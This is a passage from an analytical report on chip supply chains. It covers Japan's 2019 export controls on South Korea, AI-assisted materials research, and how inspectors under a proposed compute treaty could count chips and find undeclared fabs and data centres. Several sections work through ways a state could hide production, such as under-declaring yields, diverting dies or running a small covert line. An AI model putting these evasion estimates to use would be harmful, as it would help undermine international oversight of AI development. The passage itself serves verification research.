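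These tests are also slow. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so a supplier that waited for finished chips after every change could complete only eight rounds in two years. Fabs save time by running only the steps that a material affects, but this misses some problems. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo says a new resist takes up to two years to develop (Taipei Times, 2019).

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

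In July 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film for flexible displays. Exporters now needed a separate licence for each contract. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls, but the two countries were also in a dispute over wartime labour. South Korea was home to two of the world's largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, and had little warning, so the case shows how quickly an advanced industry can replace materials that suddenly become hard to buy.

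*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compares Japan's exports to South Korea of the three materials it put under export controls with its exports of other products and to other countries. Exports of hydrogen fluoride (HF) to South Korea fell by 87.9% in value and 97.5% in quantity, and in 2021 both were still far below their level before the controls. The controls did not reduce exports of the other two materials. The resist controls covered only the type used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and in December 2019 Japan began allowing three-year licences for some sales.

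| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | 2022 | Main replacement | Time to Korean mass production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF | 32.2% | 7.7% | Korean acid and gas | About six months for acid, a year for gas |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | Belgian imports, then some Korean EUV resist | About three years |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Thin glass in Samsung's folding phones | – |

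The import shares come from Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. They cover broader categories than the restricted products, so they are only a rough guide to dependence on the most advanced grades.

Soulbrain, the main Korean supplier of HF, was quick partly because it already made the acid and needed to make it purer. Japan resumed its exports when the company announced its success in January 2020, according to ETNews. The restrictions had also hurt Japanese suppliers. One of them, Stella Chemifa, saw its operating profit fall by 88% in a single quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*

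EUV resist took much longer. Dongjin Semichem, a Korean chemical company, began supplying it to Samsung for mass production in 2022. An industry source told ETNews that suppliers struggle to develop such materials unless chipmakers test them on real production lines. Samsung had the EUV machines to test Dongjin's resist this way, and did so.

Some of the replacement supply was less independent of Japan than it looked. The Belgian resist probably came from a joint venture between JSR and the research centre imec, so Samsung was still buying Japanese technology. Makioka and Zhang also found that Japanese HF exports to the United States nearly doubled, perhaps because some of the HF was being shipped on to South Korea. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, told Asia Business Daily that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost 100. That premium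 is small for a chipmaker if it keeps its fabs running.

Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023. By 2025 South Korea still had not replaced all the materials it bought from Japan, which SemiMedia reports still dominated the supply of dry HF and EUV resist. Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026) says Korean HF producers get about 90% of their raw material from China. If that is right, South Korea reduced its dependence on Japan by relying on China.

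A country under quarantine would find all of this harder than South Korea did, because South Korea could still buy from Europe and the United States, and Japan continued to license many sales. China has large fabs and immersion DUV machines, so it can test resists for its 7 nm chips, but it has no production EUV machine to qualify an EUV resist. Controls on machines therefore also make it harder for a country to develop its own materials.

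China's dependence on Japanese photoresist is hard to measure from outside. In June 2026 a rumour spread on Chinese social media that Japan's four main producers had stopped taking Chinese orders. 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, found no official confirmation. Chinese imports of Japanese resist had risen slightly in the first five months of the year, to 21,100 tonnes.

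The same commentary cites a blogger who says that new Chinese orders for ArF resist, which is used in 193 nm machines, had almost stopped. SMIC needs this resist for its 7 nm chips. Its fabs were still running near full capacity in the third quarter, which makes a complete cut-off unlikely, though most of their output is older chips. According to the commentary, Chinese suppliers meet over 60% of demand for the simplest resists but less than 5% for the next grade up. China would probably need years to replace the advanced resists, but the Korean case suggests two or three years rather than ten for materials that China can test.

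### Know-how and the people who have it

Some of the knowledge needed to run a fab is in manuals and machine settings. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an experienced engineer may recognise from a faint pattern of defects that a particular pump is wearing out. Intel once dealt with the limits of written instructions through a policy called Copy Exactly. When it built a new fab, it copied an existing one down to small details, because nobody could be sure which details mattered.

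*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, notes that the same written procedure can produce different results on different equipment, so researchers have to record what happened as well as what they told the machine to do. A stolen chipmaking recipe is therefore less useful to a fab with different machines.

Chipmaking know-how spreads mainly through engineers who change employers. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC engineer, went to Samsung in 2011 and then to SMIC in 2017. Samsung caught up with TSMC at the 14 nm node a few years after he arrived, and SMIC reached 14 nm and then 7 nm while he jointly led it. Both companies had thousands of engineers, so he cannot have done this alone, but he knew which approaches had already failed at TSMC. CSIS reports that SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker with links to Huawei, has also recruited aggressively from foreign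 competitors. Former ASML employees helped build China's EUV prototype.

Governments have more trouble controlling people than machines. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, and some left their jobs there as a result. Washington has no such authority over most Taiwanese, Korean or Dutch engineers. Once engineers have trained their colleagues, later restrictions cannot take that knowledge back.

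Moving a process takes time, even with the right people. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced staff from Taiwan to help. TSMC was moving its own technology with the full support of the US government and every supplier, so a defecting state would be unlikely to move faster.

### Why fabs are large, and whether small ones could work

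The high fixed costs of making chips favour large producers. The US International Trade Commission notes that about ten companies made 80% of the world's main type of computer memory in 1995. By 2014, three companies made more than 90%. Processing a wafer also has a fixed cost that rises at more advanced nodes, which is one reason the industry moved to larger wafers, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain.

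An EUV machine costs around $200 million, so its owner wants to keep it busy. At 150 wafers an hour and 80% uptime, it makes about 86,000 exposures a month, enough for 5,800 wafers if each needs 15 EUV exposures. The fab needs enough etching, deposition and cleaning tools to keep up. Engineers at a large fab also find the causes of rare defects sooner, because they have more wafers to examine.

A covert project needs far fewer chips than a profitable fab produces. A mature fab gets about 29 good dies of the largest size from each wafer, so ten thousand processors would take about 350 wafers, or two days of that EUV machine's capacity. But making even a few hundred wafers requires nearly every type of machine in a full-size fab.

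Japan's Minimal Fab project uses machines about 30 cm wide to process wafers 12.5 mm across. The wafers travel in sealed containers, so the building does not need a clean room. A whole production line costs a small fraction of what an ordinary fab does. The system is useful for making sensors and simple circuits and for training people, but it prints features of around 500 nm. Each wafer has an area of only 1.2 cm², too small to hold even one of the Ascend 950's relatively small processor dies.

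Atomic Semi, an American start-up, wants to build small fabs that make chips quickly, using tools it designs itself. One founder, Sam Zeloof, had earlier made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. The other, Jim Keller, has designed processors for Apple, AMD and Tesla. Atomic Semi has shown nothing close to Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Its approach could eventually make chip prototypes much cheaper, but the company has to solve the same lithography problem as every other chipmaker.

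Research pilot lines are a more realistic model for a small AI chip fab. The one at imec in Belgium has full-size machines, including EUV lithography tools, and runs far fewer wafers than a commercial fab. But its latest expansion alone has a budget of €2.5 billion, and its equipment comes from the same suppliers as TSMC's. A state that copied this model could use less floor space and electricity, but it would still have to get the machines.

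### What AI has shortened so far

Discovering a material, synthesising it and producing it at scale are separate achievements. In discovery, a researcher or a model predicts that a compound should be stable and useful. Synthesis produces a sample in a laboratory. Production means making tonnes of it to the same standard and proving that it works in a fab. AI has made the most progress on discovery and the least on production.

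The best-known attempt at automated synthesis is A-Lab, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, heat them and scan the results with X-rays, while software chooses the next recipe. In 2023 the team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought many were known materials whose atoms were less ordered than the software had predicted.

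Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, later checked the data by hand and confirmed successes for 36 of 57 targets. They found four other compounds inconclusive and removed one that had been in the training data. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The lab could still make most of the compounds its software specified, which is useful to a country that wants to reproduce a known material, but the results were much weaker evidence that AI could invent a better one.

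MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for designing crystals, has faced a similar objection. In a 2026 critique cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Juelsholt argues that the model predicted compounds already in its training data.

A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Students still log in at night when a rack jams or a sample spills. Most of the gain comes from processing many samples around the clock, because the chemistry is no faster. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of A-Lab for materials that react with air. Its robots spend about 76 minutes preparing each sample, but each heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. The lab's two furnaces hold six samples each, which limits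 it to 14 samples a day however fast the robots work.

Current AI models are also better at proposing chip materials than at explaining how to make them. For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven models to invent insulators that conduct heat well, which would help cool stacked processors. The models proposed more than 500 materials that looked suitable in simulation. Only one had a plausible recipe, and the company was still trying to make the material. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced that recipe, but 81% of its recipes had critical flaws. These results date from summer 2026, and newer models may do better.

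Controlling a process is closer to what fab engineers do. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a machine that deposits thin films. In 18 experiments, the agents found that a battery material formed good crystals only between 650 and 690 °C, and they wrote an explanation that people could check. A fab needs more, because its films must be equally good across a 300 mm wafer and from one wafer to the next.

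Lam Research, an American toolmaker, compared engineers with algorithms on a simulated etching task in 2023. Each had to find machine settings that produced a hole of the right shape, and each test cost money. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms working alone usually did worse, but an engineer who did the rough tuning and then handed over to an algorithm reached it for about half that cost. Chipmakers rarely publish comparable results from real production lines, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI has improved yields at TSMC or SMIC.

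AI has sped up parts of chip design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that adapting the company's basic circuit blocks to a new node had taken about ten people most of a year, and that AI could do most of it in days. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves code, simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google then included in a future TPU. These tools could let more countries design AI chips. But designers also need a process design kit, the rules and circuit data that a fab provides for each node, so they still depend on a fab willing to work with them.

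### Whether AI will bring the barriers down

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, told Sisson, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them." Companies are investing on similar expectations. Amazon has committed up to $100 million to automated materials research with the start-up Lila Sciences, according to Newsroom America. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that another start-up, Periodic Labs, is training AI agents to help a chipmaker with overheating chips.

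The argument that AI will soon remove these barriers depends mainly on AI acquiring tacit knowledge. Fabs record huge amounts of data from their machines, and an AI model trained on this data could learn much of what engineers know from experience. A government could then run as many copies of the model as it had computing power for, while training an engineer takes years. Robots could carry out the model's instructions day and night. A country short of experts would no longer need to recruit them abroad, and controls on people would lose most of their value.

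One weakness in this argument is that the best data belong to TSMC, Samsung and their suppliers. A defecting state would have to steal that data or train its model on data from its own fabs, which contain fewer successes. A model that was good at physics and chemistry in general would depend less on such records. Models are improving quickly, so this weakness may not last.

Testing is a more durable obstacle. If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest limits the total gain:

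overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a resist takes two years to qualify, and people spend a third of that time on analysis and planning. If AI does this part 100 times faster, the project is only 1.5 times faster and still takes 16 months. If AI also halves the number of tests by choosing better experiments, the total falls to about eight months.

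How far AI lowers the barriers therefore depends more on whether it can reduce the number of tests than on its speed. The Lam and Takahara experiments suggest that it can reduce them when engineers know what they are looking for. It will help less with rare and unexpected failures, which a fab has to run thousands of wafers to find. But a state that mainly wants a few thousand AI chips could skip much of this testing and accept the ruined wafers, as it could accept SMIC's low yields.

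Equipment and scale will delay progress for longer. An AI model might work out how to polish an EUV mirror, but someone would still have to build the polishing machines and the instruments to check the result. A-Lab makes small samples of powder, while chemical companies make thousands of tonnes. A plant that purifies HF takes time to build even if an AI designs it. AI could help with all of this work, but no published result yet shows that it has shortened the time needed to qualify a material in a fab or build a plant to make it.

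AI will probably weaken the barriers in design and process tuning first, then those in resists and other chemicals that a country can test on machines it already has. EUV mirrors will likely remain difficult to make well after that. China would benefit most, because it has the fabs, chemical industry and engineers to use a model's suggestions. A country without a fab could get the same suggestions but would have nowhere to test them. The first clear sign of a change might be a Chinese fab qualifying a domestic ArF resist in months instead of years.

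## Monitoring chip factories and finding an undeclared one

So few fabs can make AI chips that inspectors could in principle watch all the known ones. Under a compute treaty, they would count the chips each fab makes, track them to a data centre and look for undeclared fabs. To count the chips, inspectors mostly need access to the fabs. Finding an undeclared fab is harder, especially in a country that builds its own chipmaking machines.

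### What a treaty would require of chipmakers

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and confine any cluster larger than 16 H100e to a declared data centre. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips, including those that make HBM, package chips or assemble servers. Inspectors would track each new chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

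How much work this involves depends on how "potentially" is defined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chip production below 20. But SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines, which many other fabs use for older chips, so a strict reading would add dozens of fabs that have never made an AI chip. The draft leaves the definition to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

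Article VI is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, provided the technical body tracked them. To sell a chipmaking machine, even to a buyer in its own country, a company would need the unanimous consent of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block sales within the other country, such as a Shanghai toolmaker's sale to SMIC or an American toolmaker's sale to Intel. MIRI wants the stricter rule because an AI chip typically lasts a few years, while a fab can keep producing chips for much longer. Without the stricter rule, a country could join, build up its industry and then leave. The Council could also cap annual chip production, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or machines to non-members.

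Chipmaking machines are easier to follow than chips. One EUV machine travels in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, according to The Republic of Agora (2024), whereas a small freight box can hold 609 H100s. Parts are harder to control than whole machines. StratNews Global reports that the team behind China's EUV prototype could get older ASML components on secondary markets.

Most of the fabs that matter are in Taiwan, whose status makes it hard to sign a treaty alongside Beijing. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

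### Counting chips from wafer to data centre

Inspectors would have to account for every die on every wafer that a fab finished:

dies on finished wafers = dies sent to packaging + rejected dies + dies in storage

In a post answering the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI suggests monitoring chip factories with video cameras and manual spot checks, with inspectors counting parts at several stages. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also suggests recording production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring the fab's exits, and checking its purchases. If a fab bought enough photoresist for 6,000 wafers but declared only 5,000, inspectors would ask where the rest had gone.

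Rejected dies are the easiest part of the sum to falsify, because only the manufacturer knows its true yield. Suppose a fab processes 5,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend 950, with about 140 dies on each. If 35% of the dies work but the fab declares 30%, it can keep seven good dies from every wafer, or 35,000 a month. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 17,500 chips. If a fifth of the packages fail in assembly and each working chip equals about 0.5 H100e, the fab would divert about 84,000 H100e a year.

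Inspectors therefore need to see the rejects and watch them being destroyed. Some rejects would still be useful as slower chips. Under Article V of the draft treaty, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Negotiators would need to specify that these rules also cover loose dies and HBM stacks.

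Fabs commonly burn an identifier into each die when they test the wafer, before packaging, and these identifiers would help with the count. nacicankaya describes a scheme in which each company signs the identifier when it hands the chip on, which would let inspectors find the last known holder of a missing chip. Forging identifiers on thousands of finished chips would be impractical. Governments would update their registers of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

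Inspectors also have to know what kind of chip a fab is making. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could stay outside a missile plant and weigh or X-ray the large vehicles leaving it. Missiles are hard to disguise, but a crate of AI processors looks like a crate of other chips. Inspectors could identify AI chips by taking a sample apart, because these chips have a lot of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors also work with design software companies and fabs, so that only permitted designs reach production.

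Chipmakers have good reason to resist this much access. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's 2 nm secrets. Investigators found they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens, according to nacicankaya. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to check what a fab produces, finds that no single technique is enough and recommends that neutral third parties handle sensitive data. Counting sealed boxes of wafers reveals much less than watching the machines' settings, so inspectors could do most of the accounting without learning a fab's recipes.

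### How many wafers a hidden fab would need

Baker describes three ways to make chips secretly. A state could under-report a declared fab's output, put undeclared machines in a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. Baker proposes finding undeclared fabs through satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice.

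An undeclared fab's visibility depends on how many wafers it has to process. Suppose a state wants 100,000 H100e, about 6% of what OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. The first two columns below use Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's chips and its illustrative defect density for SMIC. The third assumes a fab that is as good as TSMC's and makes dies close to the maximum size. All three assume that 20% of packages fail.

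| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C | H100-class chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 140 | 80 | 65 |
| Yield | 35% | 18% | 45% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| H100e per chip | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| H100e per wafer, after packaging | 10 | 4.4 | 23 |
| Wafers for 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 23,000 | 4,300 |
| Months at 1,500 wafers a month | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Memory stacks | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 0.6 million |

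A state with SMIC's technology could therefore make the processors in seven to 15 months on a line handling 1,500 wafers a month. Fabrication and packaging would add about five months before the first chips were ready. A fab with TSMC's yields could finish much sooner, but it would almost certainly be in a country whose chip industry outsiders already know well.

Memory would take far more wafers than the processors. If a memory die covers 1.2 cm², about 530 fit on a wafer. At the wafer and stacking yields reported for CXMT, one wafer provides about 14 eight-layer stacks. A million stacks would take more than 70,000 wafers, seven times as many as the Ascend 950's processors would take. Making them would have taken 14 months of CXMT's entire HBM capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 5,000 wafers a month.

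A hidden HBM plant would thus be larger and easier to find than the hidden processor fab. But the state might not need one if it used slower memory, as Huawei appears to do in the Ascend 950PR. A country with a large memory industry could take the slower memory from plants that operate openly, and a treaty that monitored only HBM would miss chips made with it.

### What a fab looks like from outside

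TSMC's company-wide totals for 2023 imply that each wafer took roughly 2,000 kWh of electricity and 8 m³ of water. Advanced wafers need more, so the estimates below double both figures. The small line's electricity range also allows for air handling and other equipment that runs even when few wafers are being processed. The line's floor area is close to that of imec's clean rooms in Belgium. The lithography estimate assumes 50 immersion exposures per wafer.

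| Signature | Large fab, 50,000 wafers a month | Small line, 1,500 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Clean room | About 100,000 m² | About 10,000 m² |
| Electricity | About 270 MW | 10–20 MW |
| Water | About 26,000 m³ a day | About 800 m³ a day |
| Nitrogen | About 50,000 m³ an hour | About 1,500 m³ an hour |
| Immersion DUV machines | About 22 | One or two |
| Staff | Several thousand | Several hundred |

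Nobody could hide the large fab. It would need its own substation, water treatment works and nitrogen plant, and satellite images would show it being built years before it made a chip. The small line uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized factory and about as much water as 4,000 people do at home, and many ordinary industrial sites look similar.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching industrial development for new fabs and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a closed fab stays closed. These methods should work well on a known fab, because inspectors can compare its electricity use before and after it closes, but they would have no such baseline for a small unknown one.

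The machines and the people are more distinctive. Few other businesses need an immersion lithography machine, and a 7 nm process requires engineers who have worked on something similar. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chipmaking. The wider workforce is too large to track, since MIRI estimates that relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. Outsiders probably would not notice if a few hundred technicians changed employers, but they might notice if 30 senior process engineers stopped publishing and travelling.

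### Whether a covert fab is feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that nobody can yet build a secret fab for frontier AI chips because such fabs are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They argue that when covert fabs do become feasible, these will still be larger and easier to detect than the data centres that matter at the same threshold. Their size calculations cover only data centres.

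The claim about today is right for almost every country. A state without a chip industry would have to import every machine and most of the staff, and the exporters would notice. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks it unlikely that someone will soon invent a way to make AI chips without huge fabs, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. *Article VIII* of an earlier version of MIRI's treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips.

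The claim is much weaker for China. A covert project does not need frontier chips if it can make enough slower ones, and 200,000 working Ascend 950s would provide 100,000 H100e. The factory's size would not be much of an obstacle either, because one or two lithography machines are enough. China's difficulty would be obtaining a full set of machines, and engineers who can run them, without anyone noticing they were missing.

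A finished prototype from China's EUV programme stayed out of the news for most of a year, which suggests how much the country can conceal. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) places the prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. But intelligence agencies may have known about it before the public did, and a prototype that makes no chips is easier to hide than a fab, which needs regular deliveries of wafers and chemicals.

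Whether a fab would be easier to find than a data centre depends on the scale. A data centre holding 100,000 H100e in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets would draw about 340 MW, while the small production line that made the chips would draw 10 to 20 MW. At this scale, the data centre would be much easier to find by its power use. A data centre that drew only as much power as the fab would hold 3,000 to 6,000 H100e.

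Below that size, Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison holds. A data centre can keep shrinking, but a fab that processes 100 wafers needs nearly all the machines of one that processes 1,500. A state can also divide its chips among many buildings, whereas wafers must go through hundreds of steps on one line. The comparison therefore supports their argument in the cases that worry them most, where a violation needs few chips or the owner has scattered them.

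A state in a hurry would probably hide chips it already had rather than build a fab. A MIRI researcher guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would escape a treaty's initial search, but expects inspectors to track effectively all new production. The hidden chips would gradually fail, so the threat from them would shrink. A hidden fab could keep replacing them indefinitely, so a fab matters more the longer an agreement lasts.

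China could also divert wafers from known fabs, which would be easier than building a new one. The 1,500 wafers a month in the example are about 0.3% of SMIC's total capacity for 300 mm wafers. Published estimates of China's advanced chip output differ by more than 16 times those 1,500 wafers.

### What outsiders missed at SMIC

Outsiders misjudged what SMIC was making, even though the company publishes quarterly results and anyone can buy satellite images of its fabs. In December 2020 Washington put SMIC on the Entity List, partly to stop it from making chips at 10 nm and below. In July 2022 TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale for about a year. Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor in August 2023. The following month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the US government had no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips at scale.

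A year later, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. Raimondo may have been right when she spoke, but either way the US government did not know how much one of the world's best-known chipmakers could produce.

Analysts discovered SMIC's progress because they could buy its customers' products and cut them open. A covert project would never sell its chips, so analysts would have none to examine. They would have to judge the fab by its buildings and purchases, and their assessments of SMIC were least accurate when they relied on that kind of evidence.

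Two of SMIC's buildings show the difficulty. According to Patel and colleagues, a bridge connects them, and an automated overhead track can carry wafers across it. The buildings are effectively one fab, but American regulators treated them as two. One was on the Entity List because it worked on advanced chips. The other could import most foreign tools because SMIC claimed it ran only older processes. A satellite can photograph the bridge but not the wafers inside it. Patel and colleagues assume, plausibly but without direct evidence, that SMIC uses the bridge to share restricted tools.

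Huawei's suppliers have a similar arrangement. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei had bought at least two fabs and was building three more to avoid sanctions, according to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin High-Tech, a company not on the Entity List, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the list. Analysts knew where both companies were and who controlled them, but could not tell which chips Pengjin's imported tools would make.

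Process node names are no more reliable. CXMT's 18 nm memory came under the 2022 export controls. When Washington changed how it measured the circuits a year later, the same process fell just outside the limit, and CXMT began calling it 19 nm.

Inspectors inside the fabs could have answered most of these questions by following a few boxes of wafers. Patel and colleagues recommend that export officials treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, and inspectors could treat neighbouring buildings the same way. Under *Article X* of MIRI's earlier draft, members could demand up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Officials could watch the site before the inspectors arrived and search people and vehicles leaving it.

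Twenty visits a year would cover only a small share of China's chip production lines. The toolmaker AMEC alone has equipment on more than 220 lines, and at one line per visit, inspectors would need 11 years to see them all. They would have to rely on tips from intelligence agencies, as nuclear inspectors usually have to find undeclared sites.

### When the suppliers are domestic

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese fabs comes from the companies that equip them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing two years earlier. They could see that growth without entering a fab. Foreign machines also need spare parts and service for as long as they run. Patel and colleagues think Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, and perhaps unable to operate,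 within six months if foreign suppliers cut them off. Each repair visit gives a supplier another chance to learn where a machine is and whether it is working.

Chinese toolmakers do not have to share such records with foreign governments. ASML publishes its sales of immersion machines, but the only figures for Aishengna's sales come from one unnamed person. The hidden fab in the example would need only one or two of these machines. If Aishengna made 22 in 2027 instead of the planned 20, no foreign analyst could be sure of noticing.

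Domestic machines also make older sales records less useful. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese fabs often install a local machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both to improve the local one. Once the local machine is good enough, the foreign one can be used elsewhere, and its original sales record no longer shows where it is. Baker's proposal would address this by requiring states to declare the machines themselves, not only new sales, and to keep their locations up to date.

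The stated aim of China's EUV programme is to make advanced chips using only domestic technology, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. China wants to escape American control of the supply chain, but success would also remove the best source of evidence about hidden production.

Tracking sales of materials would be a poor substitute. A line processing 1,500 wafers a month would use about 150 litres of photoresist, assuming 50 immersion exposures per wafer and about 2 ml for each. China imported more than 4,000 tonnes of Japanese photoresist a month in early 2026, so such a small amount would be hard to notice. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

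If China joined a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors could recover much of this information by counting machines as they left the toolmakers' factories, because Article VI covers key inputs as well as chips. If China later withdrew, *Article XV* of the earlier draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and remove its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, which no nuclear power is likely to do willingly. If inspectors first arrived in 2030, they would depend on the toolmakers' own records to learn how many machines had already shipped and who had bought them.

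## Finding an undeclared data centre

If inspectors never learn about a fab, or arrive after it has made its chips, they can still look for the buildings where the chips run. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so a data centre needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Outsiders can usually recognise a data centre from space once it reaches about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A much smaller data centre looks like a supermarket or an office block, and finding it takes purchase records, informants or inspectors.

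### What satellites show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most informative, because their capacity has to match the heat from the computers. Epoch AI measures them in satellite images and estimates how much heat each can remove:

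IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, based on seven towers with two 5.5 m fans each, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

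The model works only if analysts identify the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are a bigger problem because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips, enough to draw 10 MW or more. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

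Ordinary satellite photographs are better for following a known site than for finding a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Old images are easier to obtain than recent ones, and a finished data centre changes little. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings. In one of its cases, the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Treaty inspectors could check a government's declarations against satellite images in the same way.

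Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had permission for only 15. But a state can close its airspace, and would probably close it to a rival.

Satellites with infrared cameras can measure a site's heat without the host country's permission. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. SatVu, which makes such images, markets them in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* to investors who want to know when a site starts operating. Cold stores and chemical plants also give off steady heat, so infrared images are more useful for showing that a suspected data centre is running than for finding it.

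### Why detection weakens below 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit mainly on cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 m², so a row of large cooling towers beside it looks out of place. Smaller data centres use the same equipment as many other businesses:

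| Computing power | Electricity | Visible cooling | Where else it is found | Others with a similar electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
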